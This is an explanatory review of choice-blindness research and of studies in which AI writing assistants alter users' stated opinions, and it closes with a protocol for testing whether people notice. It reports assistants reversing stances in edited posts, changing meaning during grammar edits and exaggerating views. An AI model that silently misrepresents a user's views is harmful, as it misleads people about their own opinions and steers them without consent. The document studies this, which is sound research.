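# Testing whether people accept an AI's altered account of their own views without noticing

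## What the test asks and the experiments behind it

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that a choice or answer presented as their own is not the one they gave. Researchers, most of them at Lund University in Sweden, coined the term in 2005 after an experiment with photographs and a card trick. The effect now matters to people who use AI assistants to summarise, rewrite or complete descriptions of their own values, attitudes, traits, habits, feelings or reasons. An assistant can return a description that differs from the one the person wrote, and the person may take it for their own. Methods for measuring how often this happens come from psychological research on choice blindness and on confabulation, which is sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real ones.

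A user might tell an assistant that security matters more to her than freedom. The assistant then writes a summary of her views that ranks freedom above security, and she reads and approves it. When the assistant asks why she feels that way, she explains that she has never trusted a state that watches everybody.

At least four things could have happened. She may not have noticed that the assistant had replaced her statement with a different one and presented it as hers. She may have noticed and let it pass because one wrong line did not seem worth correcting. The summary may have persuaded her, so that she did put freedom first by the time she approved it. Or she may never have ranked the two before the conversation and would have approved either version. Only the first case, failing to notice, is choice blindness. People often change their minds because of something they read, and if she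 had no settled view, it is hard to say what the assistant got wrong beyond her words.

Asking a person whether an AI's altered summary reflects her views doesn't show whether she noticed the change. She will say yes if she overlooked it, if she wants to be done with the question, or if the summary changed her mind and now describes her view accurately. If she had no view, she would have said yes to the opposite summary too. The question also gives her a reason to check the text, which she may not have had before.

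### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, put 120 people in roughly this user's position, but with faces instead of opinions. Each participant saw fifteen pairs of photographs of women. For each pair, the experimenter held up both photographs, the participant pointed to the more attractive woman, and the experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some rounds the participant then picked it up and explained the choice. In the seventh, tenth and fourteenth rounds, the experimenter had hidden a card with the opposite face behind the visible picture, and slid that card across while a sleeve covered the original. About two seconds later, the participant was holding the face they had rejected and explaining why they had chosen it.

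The researchers excluded two people who noticed the trick when it was performed clumsily. In the remaining 354 altered rounds, participants gave a sign at the time that something was wrong (concurrent detection) in only 46, or 13%. To measure retrospective detection, the researchers interviewed everyone afterwards, starting with open questions about anything odd and ending with a description of the switches. People who then said they had noticed a switch looked through their pictures and picked out the ones they suspected. On the most generous count, which includes correct picks by people who also picked unaltered pictures, participants caught no more than 26% of the altered rounds. The opening question alone would have produced only one retrospective detection.

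Participants did no better with faces that looked less alike. Those with unlimited time caught more switches than those who had two or five seconds, but even they objected in no more than 27% of altered rounds when the faces were dissimilar. The interviewer then described a hypothetical experiment with switched faces to the people who had so far voiced no suspicion. Of those who had missed every switch, 84% said they would have noticed. So there is probably little point in asking users of an assistant whether they would catch an altered summary.

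Some of the people who said nothing may have noticed and kept quiet. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, studied this in 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16. The pupils chose between pairs of objects on a screen, and in the fourth of five rounds the computer presented the chair they had rejected as their choice. About one in ten objected at the time, while more than half identified the swap afterwards. The difference could include pupils who saw the wrong chair and said nothing, but pupils also read in the later questionnaire that the experimenters had altered some participants' choices, which was a strong hint. A wish to please does not seem to explain the silence, since pupils' scores on a scale of need for approval had no significant correlation with detection, either at the time (.12) or afterwards (.14).

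Johansson and colleagues concede that most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if the task had been to look for them. Their result applies to people who are relaxed and unsuspicious, as most people probably are when they read a summary of their own words.

A harder problem in extending the result to values is that participants chose between strangers' faces, and their preferences may have been very slight. The card trick cannot distinguish people who failed to notice the switch from people who hardly had a preference. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reports the effect with options that contrast more strongly. Supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then unknowingly sampled the rejected one again. They caught no more than a third of the switches. Experiments that alter people's own survey answers are closer still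 to the case of the user and her summary.

### Confabulated reasons and the stockings study

People who missed a switch went on to explain the substituted choice as if it were their own. In Johansson and colleagues' example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman said it was for her dark hair. That cannot have been the reason for the original choice, so the explanation is confabulation in the strict sense. Other participants gave reasons that fit their original choice, like the one who said "because she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn face. Raters who did not know which rounds had been altered judged the explanations from those rounds to be just as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices.

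Decades earlier, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had argued that people routinely do something like this. Their best-known evidence came from a consumer survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

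From this and many other studies, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by observing how they reached it. Weave and sheerness seem like sensible reasons for liking a stocking, so people cite those rather than its place on the table. On this account, an explanation is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

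If the thesis is right, outsiders should be able to tell what influenced a person's judgment as well as that person can. Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts in a job applicant's file, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had women read the file and rate her. The readers then said how each fact had affected their ratings, and other women who never saw the file guessed the effects. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' reports correlated −.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders were about as wrong.

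In another experiment from the same review, Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions under conditions that felt voluntary, and the students' opinions moved towards the essays. When asked what their opinion had been a week earlier, the students said it had been the same as now. A user whom the summary has persuaded could likewise say, sincerely, that she has always put freedom first, so asking about her earlier view does not show whether the summary persuaded her or she failed to notice the change.

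Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that some other reason may have mattered more to them than position did. Testing more shoppers also would not show that any particular shopper's reason was false, because the position effect is a fact about the group. Switching a photograph sometimes lets researchers show this for an individual. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to revive a line of research that nobody was continuing, although the 1977 article had been widely cited.

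### What people do know about themselves

The main objection to drawing large conclusions from the stocking experiment is that a wrong report about causes does not show that all self-knowledge is inference. A shopper can be mistaken about why she likes the right-hand pair and still be right that she likes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nisbett and Wilson never denied this, since they held that people have access to their attitudes but not to the processes behind them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further, arguing that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection can fairly be expected to reveal only the process. Wilson later took a more sceptical view, and in *Self-Knowledge* he and Dunn count attitudes and self-esteem among the areas where much lies outside consciousness.

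The strongest recent evidence against the 1977 thesis is in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. Stated and actual weights had average correlations of .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for films. A sample of decision scientists had predicted .44 for the homes. Outside observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did.

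That advantage over observers is hard to reconcile with the 1977 thesis. High accuracy alone would be consistent with it, since the attributes were in plain view and were obvious reasons for choosing a home. Participants were also told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that such an instruction might make people accurate.

The claim that survives is narrower than the original thesis, but it is enough to make the test worth running. People sometimes give sincere, fluent reasons that cannot be the real ones, and listeners cannot tell these from other reasons by how they sound. It does not follow that most reasons are of this kind. The user's remark about a state that watches everybody is a confabulation if she offers it as her reason for what she originally wrote. If the summary has changed her mind, the remark may be a good reason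 for what she now thinks.

### Stored or constructed preferences

The summary can misreport a user's view only if the user already had one. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic borrows a joke from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic largely agrees with the third. He argues that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind.

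On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Players chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put the higher price on the long shot. Players focused on the odds when choosing and on the money when pricing, and it is not obvious which answer is their true preference.

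There are limits to how far people construct their preferences when asked. Economists eventually made preference reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports that context affects people's choices more than the prices they would pay, because a price invites comparison with standards outside the experiment, such as what similar goods cost. A person who has argued about security and freedom for twenty years presumably has more to draw on than a casino player evaluating two unfamiliar bets. *People confabulate with high confidence* links this to choice blindness by finding that people confabulate confidently when a decision had only weak internal support.

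The rival view is that preferences are stored, and that people misremember them or misremember what they said. On this view, the user put security first and still does, but she has forgotten what she typed or whether the sentence in front of her is hers, which is a failure of source memory. Sauerland and colleagues describe the choice blindness task as deciding whether the returned choice is one's own recollection or somebody else's contribution.

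The two views suggest different predictions about what she will say next week. If she has only misremembered her message, she should put security first again when asked a fresh question without the summary. If she built her answer from what was in front of her, her next answer will depend on what is in front of her then. The results so far fit either view. When Johansson, Hall and Chater let people choose a second time between the same faces, they picked the same face again in 93% of unaltered pairs but only 56% of altered ones. That looks like a new preference, but someone who wrongly remembers choosing a face may also choose it again to be consistent. Simon and co-authors (2008) found that preferences shifted while people were making a decision and had returned to their starting point a week later, and in another experiment within 15 minutes. They conclude that people construct preferences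 for the decision at hand, but a stored preference that returned after a temporary shift would produce much the same results.

### What a study can measure

A study can measure four things when a user responds to an altered account of her views: noticing, acceptance, the reasons she gives, and her later answers. Noticing includes objecting at the time, reporting the change afterwards, and covert detection, meaning signs that she registered the change without reporting it. Acceptance covers whether she approves, edits, or sends the text, or rates it as a fair account of her. A study has to record noticing and acceptance separately, because a person who notices the error and lets it pass will accept the text just as someone who missed it would.

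Her reasons may fit only the altered summary, only her original message, or both. A reason that fits only the original suggests that she can still draw on her first answer, even if she approved the summary. A reason that fits only the summary is harder to interpret, because she may have overlooked the change or been persuaded by the summary.

Asking users again later helps to separate those who went along with the altered summary from those who changed their minds. A user who let the error pass should put security first again, while one who was persuaded should keep choosing freedom for at least a while. A user with no settled view may drift in either direction, even after an accurate summary, so a study needs a control group whose answers come back unaltered in the same format. If a third of that group gives a different answer the following week, a shift of one third among people who read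 an altered summary is no evidence that the alteration changed anyone's answer.

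## Finding out how assistants alter what people say

In the earlier example, the summary swapped the order of two of the user's values. Researchers could test people with that alteration, but they would learn little about everyday use unless assistants make similar ones. So before designing a test, it helps to know whether and how assistants alter people's statements when nobody has asked them to change the meaning.

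### Essays that took no side

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to a control group that wrote alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as much or as little as they liked. They then grouped those 55 by how much of the text the assistant had written, and classed 27 as heavy users. A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or took no side.

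The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would be.

Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions. That may be so, but the researchers had not asked anyone beforehand what they thought about money, and people chose for themselves whether to use the assistant heavily. People with no firm opinion may be readier to let an assistant write the essay, and a neutral essay would then represent them quite well. The heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. The heavy users had therefore noticed these shortcomings and accepted them.

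### Changes of meaning in grammar edits

The same team also studied what assistants do to a text that already states a view. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting grammar, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

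The researchers measured changes in meaning with sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which are coordinates in a space where texts with similar content lie close together. The researchers plotted every draft and revision along the two dimensions on which the essays differed most, then drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, whichever model did the editing.

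Some changes were obvious without measurement. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", deleted "perhaps", and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's comparison, so a point in favour of the cars is now given as a reason for not having them yet.

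The evidence that models alter meaning when they are only supposed to fix grammar is weaker than this example suggests. The models were given the expert's comments, and many such comments concerned claims, evidence and reasoning. When the researchers left the comments out, the average shift from grammar edits fell to about a third for Gemini (from 0.033 to 0.012) and GPT-5 mini (from 0.042 to 0.013). The instruction for "minimal" edits also told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so large changes from those edits are not surprising.

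How far a rewrite moves a text's embedding also does not show whether the writer would object to the change. Swapping "perks" and "cons" reverses an argument but may hardly move the embedding, while a stiff, formal paraphrase that keeps every claim could move it a long way. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that AI rewriting preserved the core meaning of texts and mainly weakened the cues to who had written them. Such rewriting could also move the embedding a long way. Anyone collecting material for a test should therefore compare original and rewritten texts claim by claim, and use embeddings at most to find pairs worth reading.

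### Posts that changed sides

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured whether a text is for or against something, which is closer to what a test needs. They had nine models improve real Twitter posts and turn single-sentence arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics including abortion, gun control, feminism and the death penalty. Every model had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers took a weighted average of the scores.

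All nine models shifted opinions, mostly towards "in favour". The clearest exceptions were on atheism and the death penalty. The size of the effect is easiest to judge by how often editing moved a text to the opposite side of the issue. The table gives these rates for Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
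|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (posts) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some of these reversals are probably classifier mistakes. The classifiers misjudged about 13% of the original posts and 10% of the original arguments, and no human readers checked the edited ones. Random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, but nearly all the reversals on feminism went one way. A classifier that mistook cheerful, polished prose for support could still produce that pattern. Other reversals are unmistakable. In one case, someone had mocked alarm about cracking ice and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. The model Ministral took the sarcasm literally and returned a post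 that ended with #ClimateAction.

Test examples collected from one model may misrepresent another, and they will soon be out of date. Luna reversed far fewer posts about feminism than Gemma did, and its few reversals on atheism leaned the other way. Asking a model for its own opinion is also not a reliable way to predict how it will alter posts. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (.41) with the direction in which they pushed other people's posts. For example, they spoke favourably of atheism but tended to shift posts against it.

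Better instructions seem to help only in part. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of AI rewriting of personal narratives, found that asking the model to preserve the writer's voice made the changes smaller but left their direction largely the same. Personal narratives are closer to self-description than posts about gun control, so this study is probably the better guide to what happens when people ask for help describing themselves.

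Tsirtsis and colleagues left the reversed posts out of their main analysis because they assumed users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted them. The assumption is reasonable, but their study did not test it, since nobody had the chance to accept or reject a post. In the face experiment, people accepted and explained a choice they had not made.

### Conversations about beliefs and values

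Assistants can also shape what people believe or value without rewriting their words. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. To protect privacy, they had models read the conversations. A small model discarded those in which the issue hardly arose, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs and, separately, the user's value judgements, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe.

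Cases involving beliefs counted as severe when the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information, and cases involving value judgements when the user systematically handed moral questions over to the assistant, for instance by saying "I only trust your ethical guidance." Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 2,100 for value judgements, and mild cases in about 1 in 60 and 1 in 70. These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

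The rates also don't count people whose views changed. The researchers looked for those separately, and in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They found no case in which a user had made a value judgement at odds with their own values, but they could only have found one if the user had recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user who mistook the assistant's judgement for her own would have had nothing to mention, so the count would have been zero however common or rare such users were.

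User ratings don't fill this gap. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have made value judgements that were not their own or acted against their values. It stayed high among users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People who rate conversations may not be typical, but if the pattern holds more widely, some satisfied users could have been misled without knowing it.

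In most of these conversations, users asked for the assistant's verdict, for example on a partner or a quarrel, and the assistant presented it as its own. The severe rates therefore don't measure how often assistants attribute to people things they never said. Measuring that would require comparing what users wrote about themselves with how the assistant restated it, across a large sample of real conversations.

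### What an altered text leaves open

An altered text shows what the assistant changed, but an author who approves it may still have noticed the change. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 adults in Britain write paragraphs about political proposals. An assistant then wrote its own version from the writer's paragraph, their notes or only their rating of how much they agreed with the proposal, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers made edits only 23% of the time, and they preferred the assistant's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were assisted thought the writers sounded more extreme in those paragraphs (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8).

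Most of the writers said they did not want an assistant to make them sound more extreme. Yet in just over half of the cases where they preferred the assistant's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own had. Some may have overlooked the change. Others may have been persuaded, as can happen when people write with an opinionated assistant, or may have thought a clearer paragraph was worth a little exaggeration. When the researchers warned a new group that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, the group edited no more often and liked the assistant's version no less. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence against ignorance as the explanation. It is evidence against people simply not knowing that such changes happen, but a general warning does not identify the altered sentence, so people who know that assistants exaggerate can still miss a particular exaggeration.

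### Five kinds of alteration

The changes in these studies suggest five kinds of alteration that a test could use. The examples in the table are invented but resemble what people might tell an assistant about themselves.

| Kind | What the person wrote | What the assistant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | I think our gun laws are strict enough. | I think our gun laws are not strict enough. |
| Softening | Having more money has never made me happier. | Having more money has sometimes made me happier and sometimes not. |
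| Strengthening | I suppose I'm a feminist. | I'm a proud and committed feminist. |
| Added reason | I don't eat meat. | I don't eat meat because of what farming does to the climate. |
| Changed priority | I care about freedom, but security matters more to me. | I care about security, but freedom matters more to me. |

The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others. Reversal is well documented in the edited posts, and strengthening appears both in those posts and in the judgements of Röttger and colleagues' readers. The neutral essays about money suggest softening, but nobody knows what their writers thought. There are individual examples of assistants adding a reason. Ministral, for instance, edited a post about Donald Trump rising in the polls to add that he remained strong "because Americans keep choosing him to lead". The evidence for changed priority is the weakest.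 Anthropic gives a hypothetical example of an assistant telling someone to put self-protection before communication in a relationship, but that is advice, and the user would know it came from the assistant.

A person's approval could also mean different things for the five kinds. Someone who approves a reversal has approved the opposite of what she wrote, but someone who approves a softened or strengthened version may have noticed the change and thought the meaning close enough. An added reason contradicts nothing in the original. The vegetarian may well care about the climate and not have mentioned it, in which case she is right to agree with the sentence.

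## Designing a test that alters an earlier answer

A reversal is the easiest of these alterations to test, because someone who agrees with a statement can hardly also agree with its opposite. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed the moral opinions people had marked on a paper form, then asked them to explain the reversed opinions. Later experiments on tablets and websites use much the same method, which also suits a test with an AI assistant.

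### The moral survey

The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a two-page survey on a clipboard. Participants rated twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper covered reversed versions of some statements and showed the originals in their place. When participants folded this page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When they turned back to the first page, their own marks were beside the reversed statements.

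The experimenter then asked each participant to read out three statements from the first page and explain their ratings. Two of the three now had the opposite meaning. After each reading, the experimenter restated the answer ("so you do agree that..."), which made it hard to misunderstand what the rating implied.

Of the 160 participants, 81 rated general principles and 79 rated concrete issues then in the Swedish news. The table gives a paraphrased example of each.

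| Version | Statement the participant rated | Statement the participant read back |
|---|---|---|
| General | Protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. | Promoting citizens' welfare matters more than protecting their personal integrity. |
| Concrete | The state should not monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. | The state should monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. |

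The general example is also a changed priority, much like the summary that put freedom above security.

Participants objected on the spot to 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues. In the debriefing, they claimed to have noticed another 1.4% of the issues and another 8% or 10.6% of the principles (the article's text and table disagree). Participants therefore accepted roughly half of the reversals in both versions, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. The researchers had expected abstract principles to be easier to reverse unnoticed. The difference in on-the-spot objections disappeared once they accounted for politically active participants, who were better at catching reversed issues than reversed principles.

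To find out what people had argued for, three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings. The researchers counted an explanation as support for the reversed position only if all three raters read it that way. By this standard, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

The people who missed reversals did not seem indifferent. Their original ratings on those items averaged 2.8 on the low side of the scale and 7.2 on the high side, and even at the ends of the scale 31% of reversals went unnoticed. People with more extreme ratings noticed more reversals, but it is unclear why. A reversal turns a 9 into a 1 and a 6 into a 4, so more extreme ratings also moved further. Hall and colleagues point out that the link between extremity and detection might disappear if every rating moved the same distance.

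### Collecting the first answer

Researchers who want to contradict an answer need to record it in a form that has a clear opposite. Rating scales work well because they have a midpoint and show how strongly someone agrees. They also identify people without an opinion. Reversing a statement makes no difference to someone who rated it 5 out of 9, so Hall and colleagues had to drop 36 of their 320 altered ratings.

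A second scale can measure how certain people are. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, did this in two experiments with a tablet survey. In the first, average confidence was 70 out of 100 for altered answers that participants later corrected and 56 for those they accepted. The timing of the question matters. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, asked about confidence only after displaying the altered answer, so they measured people's confidence in an answer they had not given.

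Free text is closer to what people type to an assistant, but it has no midpoint, so it isn't always obvious what the opposite of an answer would be. For example, someone might write that security matters but that they worry about who does the watching. A forced choice has a clear opposite but doesn't show whether the person cared. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses in each of twenty rounds, and in four of those rounds the next page showed the response they had rejected as their choice. They failed to object 91% of the time. However, their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, so many of them may have had only a slight preference.

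Ratings are probably the best choice for a first test with an assistant. Asking for written reasons would make the test more like a real conversation, but it might also make the answers easier to remember.

### Choosing the items and moving the answers

Strandberg and colleagues used twelve statements about current policy. For each participant, the tablet altered the answers to two statements, chosen at random from the same four. Some statements are easier to remember or more important to people than others, so if every participant had the same two answers altered, a difference between altered and unaltered answers could come from the statements rather than the alteration.

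Altering more answers per person yields more data but makes people suspicious. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found this in an experiment where participants chose between pairs of photographs and, eight times, the computer returned the one they had rejected. Only 10 of 41 participants objected the first time, but over all eight rounds they objected 56% of the time. At the sixth altered picture, one participant told the experimenter that they had been unsure earlier, "but this time I'm very sure". Two alterations per person is a sensible compromise, provided their order is random and the researchers also report the first one separately.

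The next decision is how far to move an answer. Mirroring it across the midpoint of the scale, as in the moral survey, moves strong opinions furthest. Strandberg and colleagues instead moved answers to a random point on the opposite side of a 100-point scale, either between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85, so that the altered answer expressed a clear opinion without being extreme. Rieznik and colleagues moved answers only as far as 40 or 60, so a participant who had put 55 would have seen 40, which is barely a different opinion.

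Moving an answer further may not make the change much easier to notice. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), the experimenter moved answers to an election survey by 36 points out of 100 on average, and the changes that participants corrected were no larger than the ones they didn't. But the experimenter chose each distance by eye to make the whole form look believable, so this was not a controlled test of distance. A study meant to measure the effect of distance should set it at random.

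### Delay, visibility and explanation

In the moral survey, people saw their altered answers after completing the second page. A longer delay would give them more time to forget their answers or change their minds. When participants in Strandberg and colleagues' two experiments rated the same statements again only a few minutes later, 11% and 13% of their unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint. For a first test, giving everyone the same short delay keeps these influences small. Researchers who want to study forgetting can vary the delay at random.

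A test of whether people recognise their own views unaided should keep the original answer out of sight. In Hall and colleagues' test, the original statement came away with the slip. Wu's participants saw only the returned response, not the other one, and the list of altered rounds stayed on the server, so nobody could find it by inspecting the web page. If the original stays on screen, the test instead measures whether people bother to compare the two answers.

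Researchers disagree on whether explaining an answer helps people notice that it is wrong. In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020), participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as experience, and the researchers made many of their ratings more moderate. People who filled in a paper form and explained their ratings aloud corrected 12% of the altered ratings they discussed, while those who silently checked their answers online corrected 41%. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that giving reasons commits people to the altered answer.

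The two groups differed in too many other ways to settle this. The online participants were told to review their answers, and they took part closer to the election. The 2018 tablet experiments are better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to explain an answer or only state it. Those who explained corrected slightly more (53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second), but neither difference was statistically significant. Explaining did increase how far people later shifted towards the altered answers they had accepted. Groups whose later ratings will be compared should therefore explain the same number of answers.

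### A protocol for an assistant

The following protocol adapts the tablet survey to an assistant.

1. Participants rate twelve value statements from 0 to 100 on a web form, such as "Security matters more than freedom". They also rate their confidence in each answer. As they move the slider, the form spells out whether they are agreeing or disagreeing.
2. For each participant, the program picks four statements rated at least 20 points from the midpoint, and chance makes two of them the targets. The program does this before assigning the participant to a group, so that the targets are comparable in all groups. The researchers decide in advance what to do with people who have fewer than four such ratings.
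3. The program randomly assigns each participant to one of four groups: altered summary, faithful control, openly labelled AI suggestion or no summary.
4. A chat window opens, and in the first two groups the assistant summarises the four answers one at a time, beginning each with "You said". Participants can confirm or edit each line before the next one appears. The first line is always about a statement that is not a target, and the order of the others is random.
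5. The assistant asks for reasons for two of the answers, one of them a target.
6. After a short unrelated task, everyone rates all twelve statements again. Questions about whether they noticed anything follow, and then the debriefing.

If a participant rated the statement about security at 80, the four groups would see the following.

| Group | What appears in the chat |
|---|---|
| Altered summary | You said you disagree that security matters more than freedom (27 out of 100). |
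| Faithful control | You said you agree that security matters more than freedom (80 out of 100). |
| Openly labelled AI suggestion | This is an AI suggestion, not your answer: disagree that security matters more than freedom (27 out of 100). |
| No summary | A conversation of similar length on an unrelated subject. |

The group with labelled suggestions sees the same two accurate "You said" lines as the others, and only the target lines carry the label.

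Comparing the altered summary with the faithful control isolates the effect of the alteration, since the format, the buttons and the request for reasons are the same. In Rieznik and colleagues' web survey, participants asked to change 45% of the altered answers, but also about 7% of the unaltered ones. Without the second figure, the researchers might have mistaken some ordinary changes of mind or slips for objections to the alteration. The two accurate lines in the altered summary are a further check, but they cannot replace a separate control group, because a participant who has just caught one error may read the accurate lines differently.

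The labelled suggestion shows people the same position without telling them it is theirs. If later ratings move as far in this group as in the altered-summary group, then reading the position was enough to move them, and a false belief about one's earlier answer added little. If ratings move further after the altered summary, the extra movement came from the words "You said". Only the later ratings can be compared this way, because people who edit the suggestion are rejecting a position, while people who edit the altered summary are correcting a misquotation.

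Some participants will overlook the label. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether they had seen an AI summary, possibly because the label was in small print. So the researchers should ask everyone at the end where each line came from. They should report the result for everyone first and then for those who saw the label. Simply dropping those who missed it would remove careless readers from only one group, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

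Comparing the group given a faithful summary with the group given no summary measures the effect of having one's own answer repeated and explaining it, which might make people hold to it more firmly. The group without a summary also shows how much ratings change on their own between the first form and the second. Comparing this group with the altered group gives the total effect of a misleading summary, which combines the effects of the alteration and of discussing one's answers at all.

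Researchers also need to count the people who leave early, separately for each group. In the Argentine web survey, 33% of those who saw altered answers dropped out, compared with 27% of the controls. Some of the people who saw altered answers may have left because they noticed something wrong. If so, results based only on those who stayed would make the alterations look harder to spot than they were.

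### What changes when an assistant alters the answer

Participants can scroll back through a chat to check their original answers, which they cannot recover from an altered paper form. In the protocol, participants give their ratings on a separate form before the chat begins, so the transcript does not contain the originals. This tests recognition cleanly but differs from ordinary use, where people's own words usually appear a few lines above the summary. A second version could collect the ratings in the chat and record who scrolls back. If far fewer people then accept the alterations, the first version's result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

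Paraphrase also makes an alteration harder to notice. People expect an assistant to put things in its own words, so unfamiliar wording doesn't make them suspicious, and a vague paraphrase can fit two different opinions. Someone who rated security at 80 might accept that she "sees real limits to security" without having missed anything. The protocol therefore states both the direction and the number, much as the experimenter in the moral survey restated each answer. A later test could use looser wording, as long as the faithful control is equally loose.

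Users also expect assistants to make mistakes, which probably makes them more willing to object to an altered answer. A participant in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, said after reading about one error that "I would expect it to make a mistake again". People who caught a reversal in the moral survey blamed themselves for misreading or for marking the wrong end of the scale, whereas a user can blame the assistant. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Strandberg and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the higher correction rate in their online study of Clinton and Trump, which is that people have seen software fail but have hardly ever seen a paper form change its answers.

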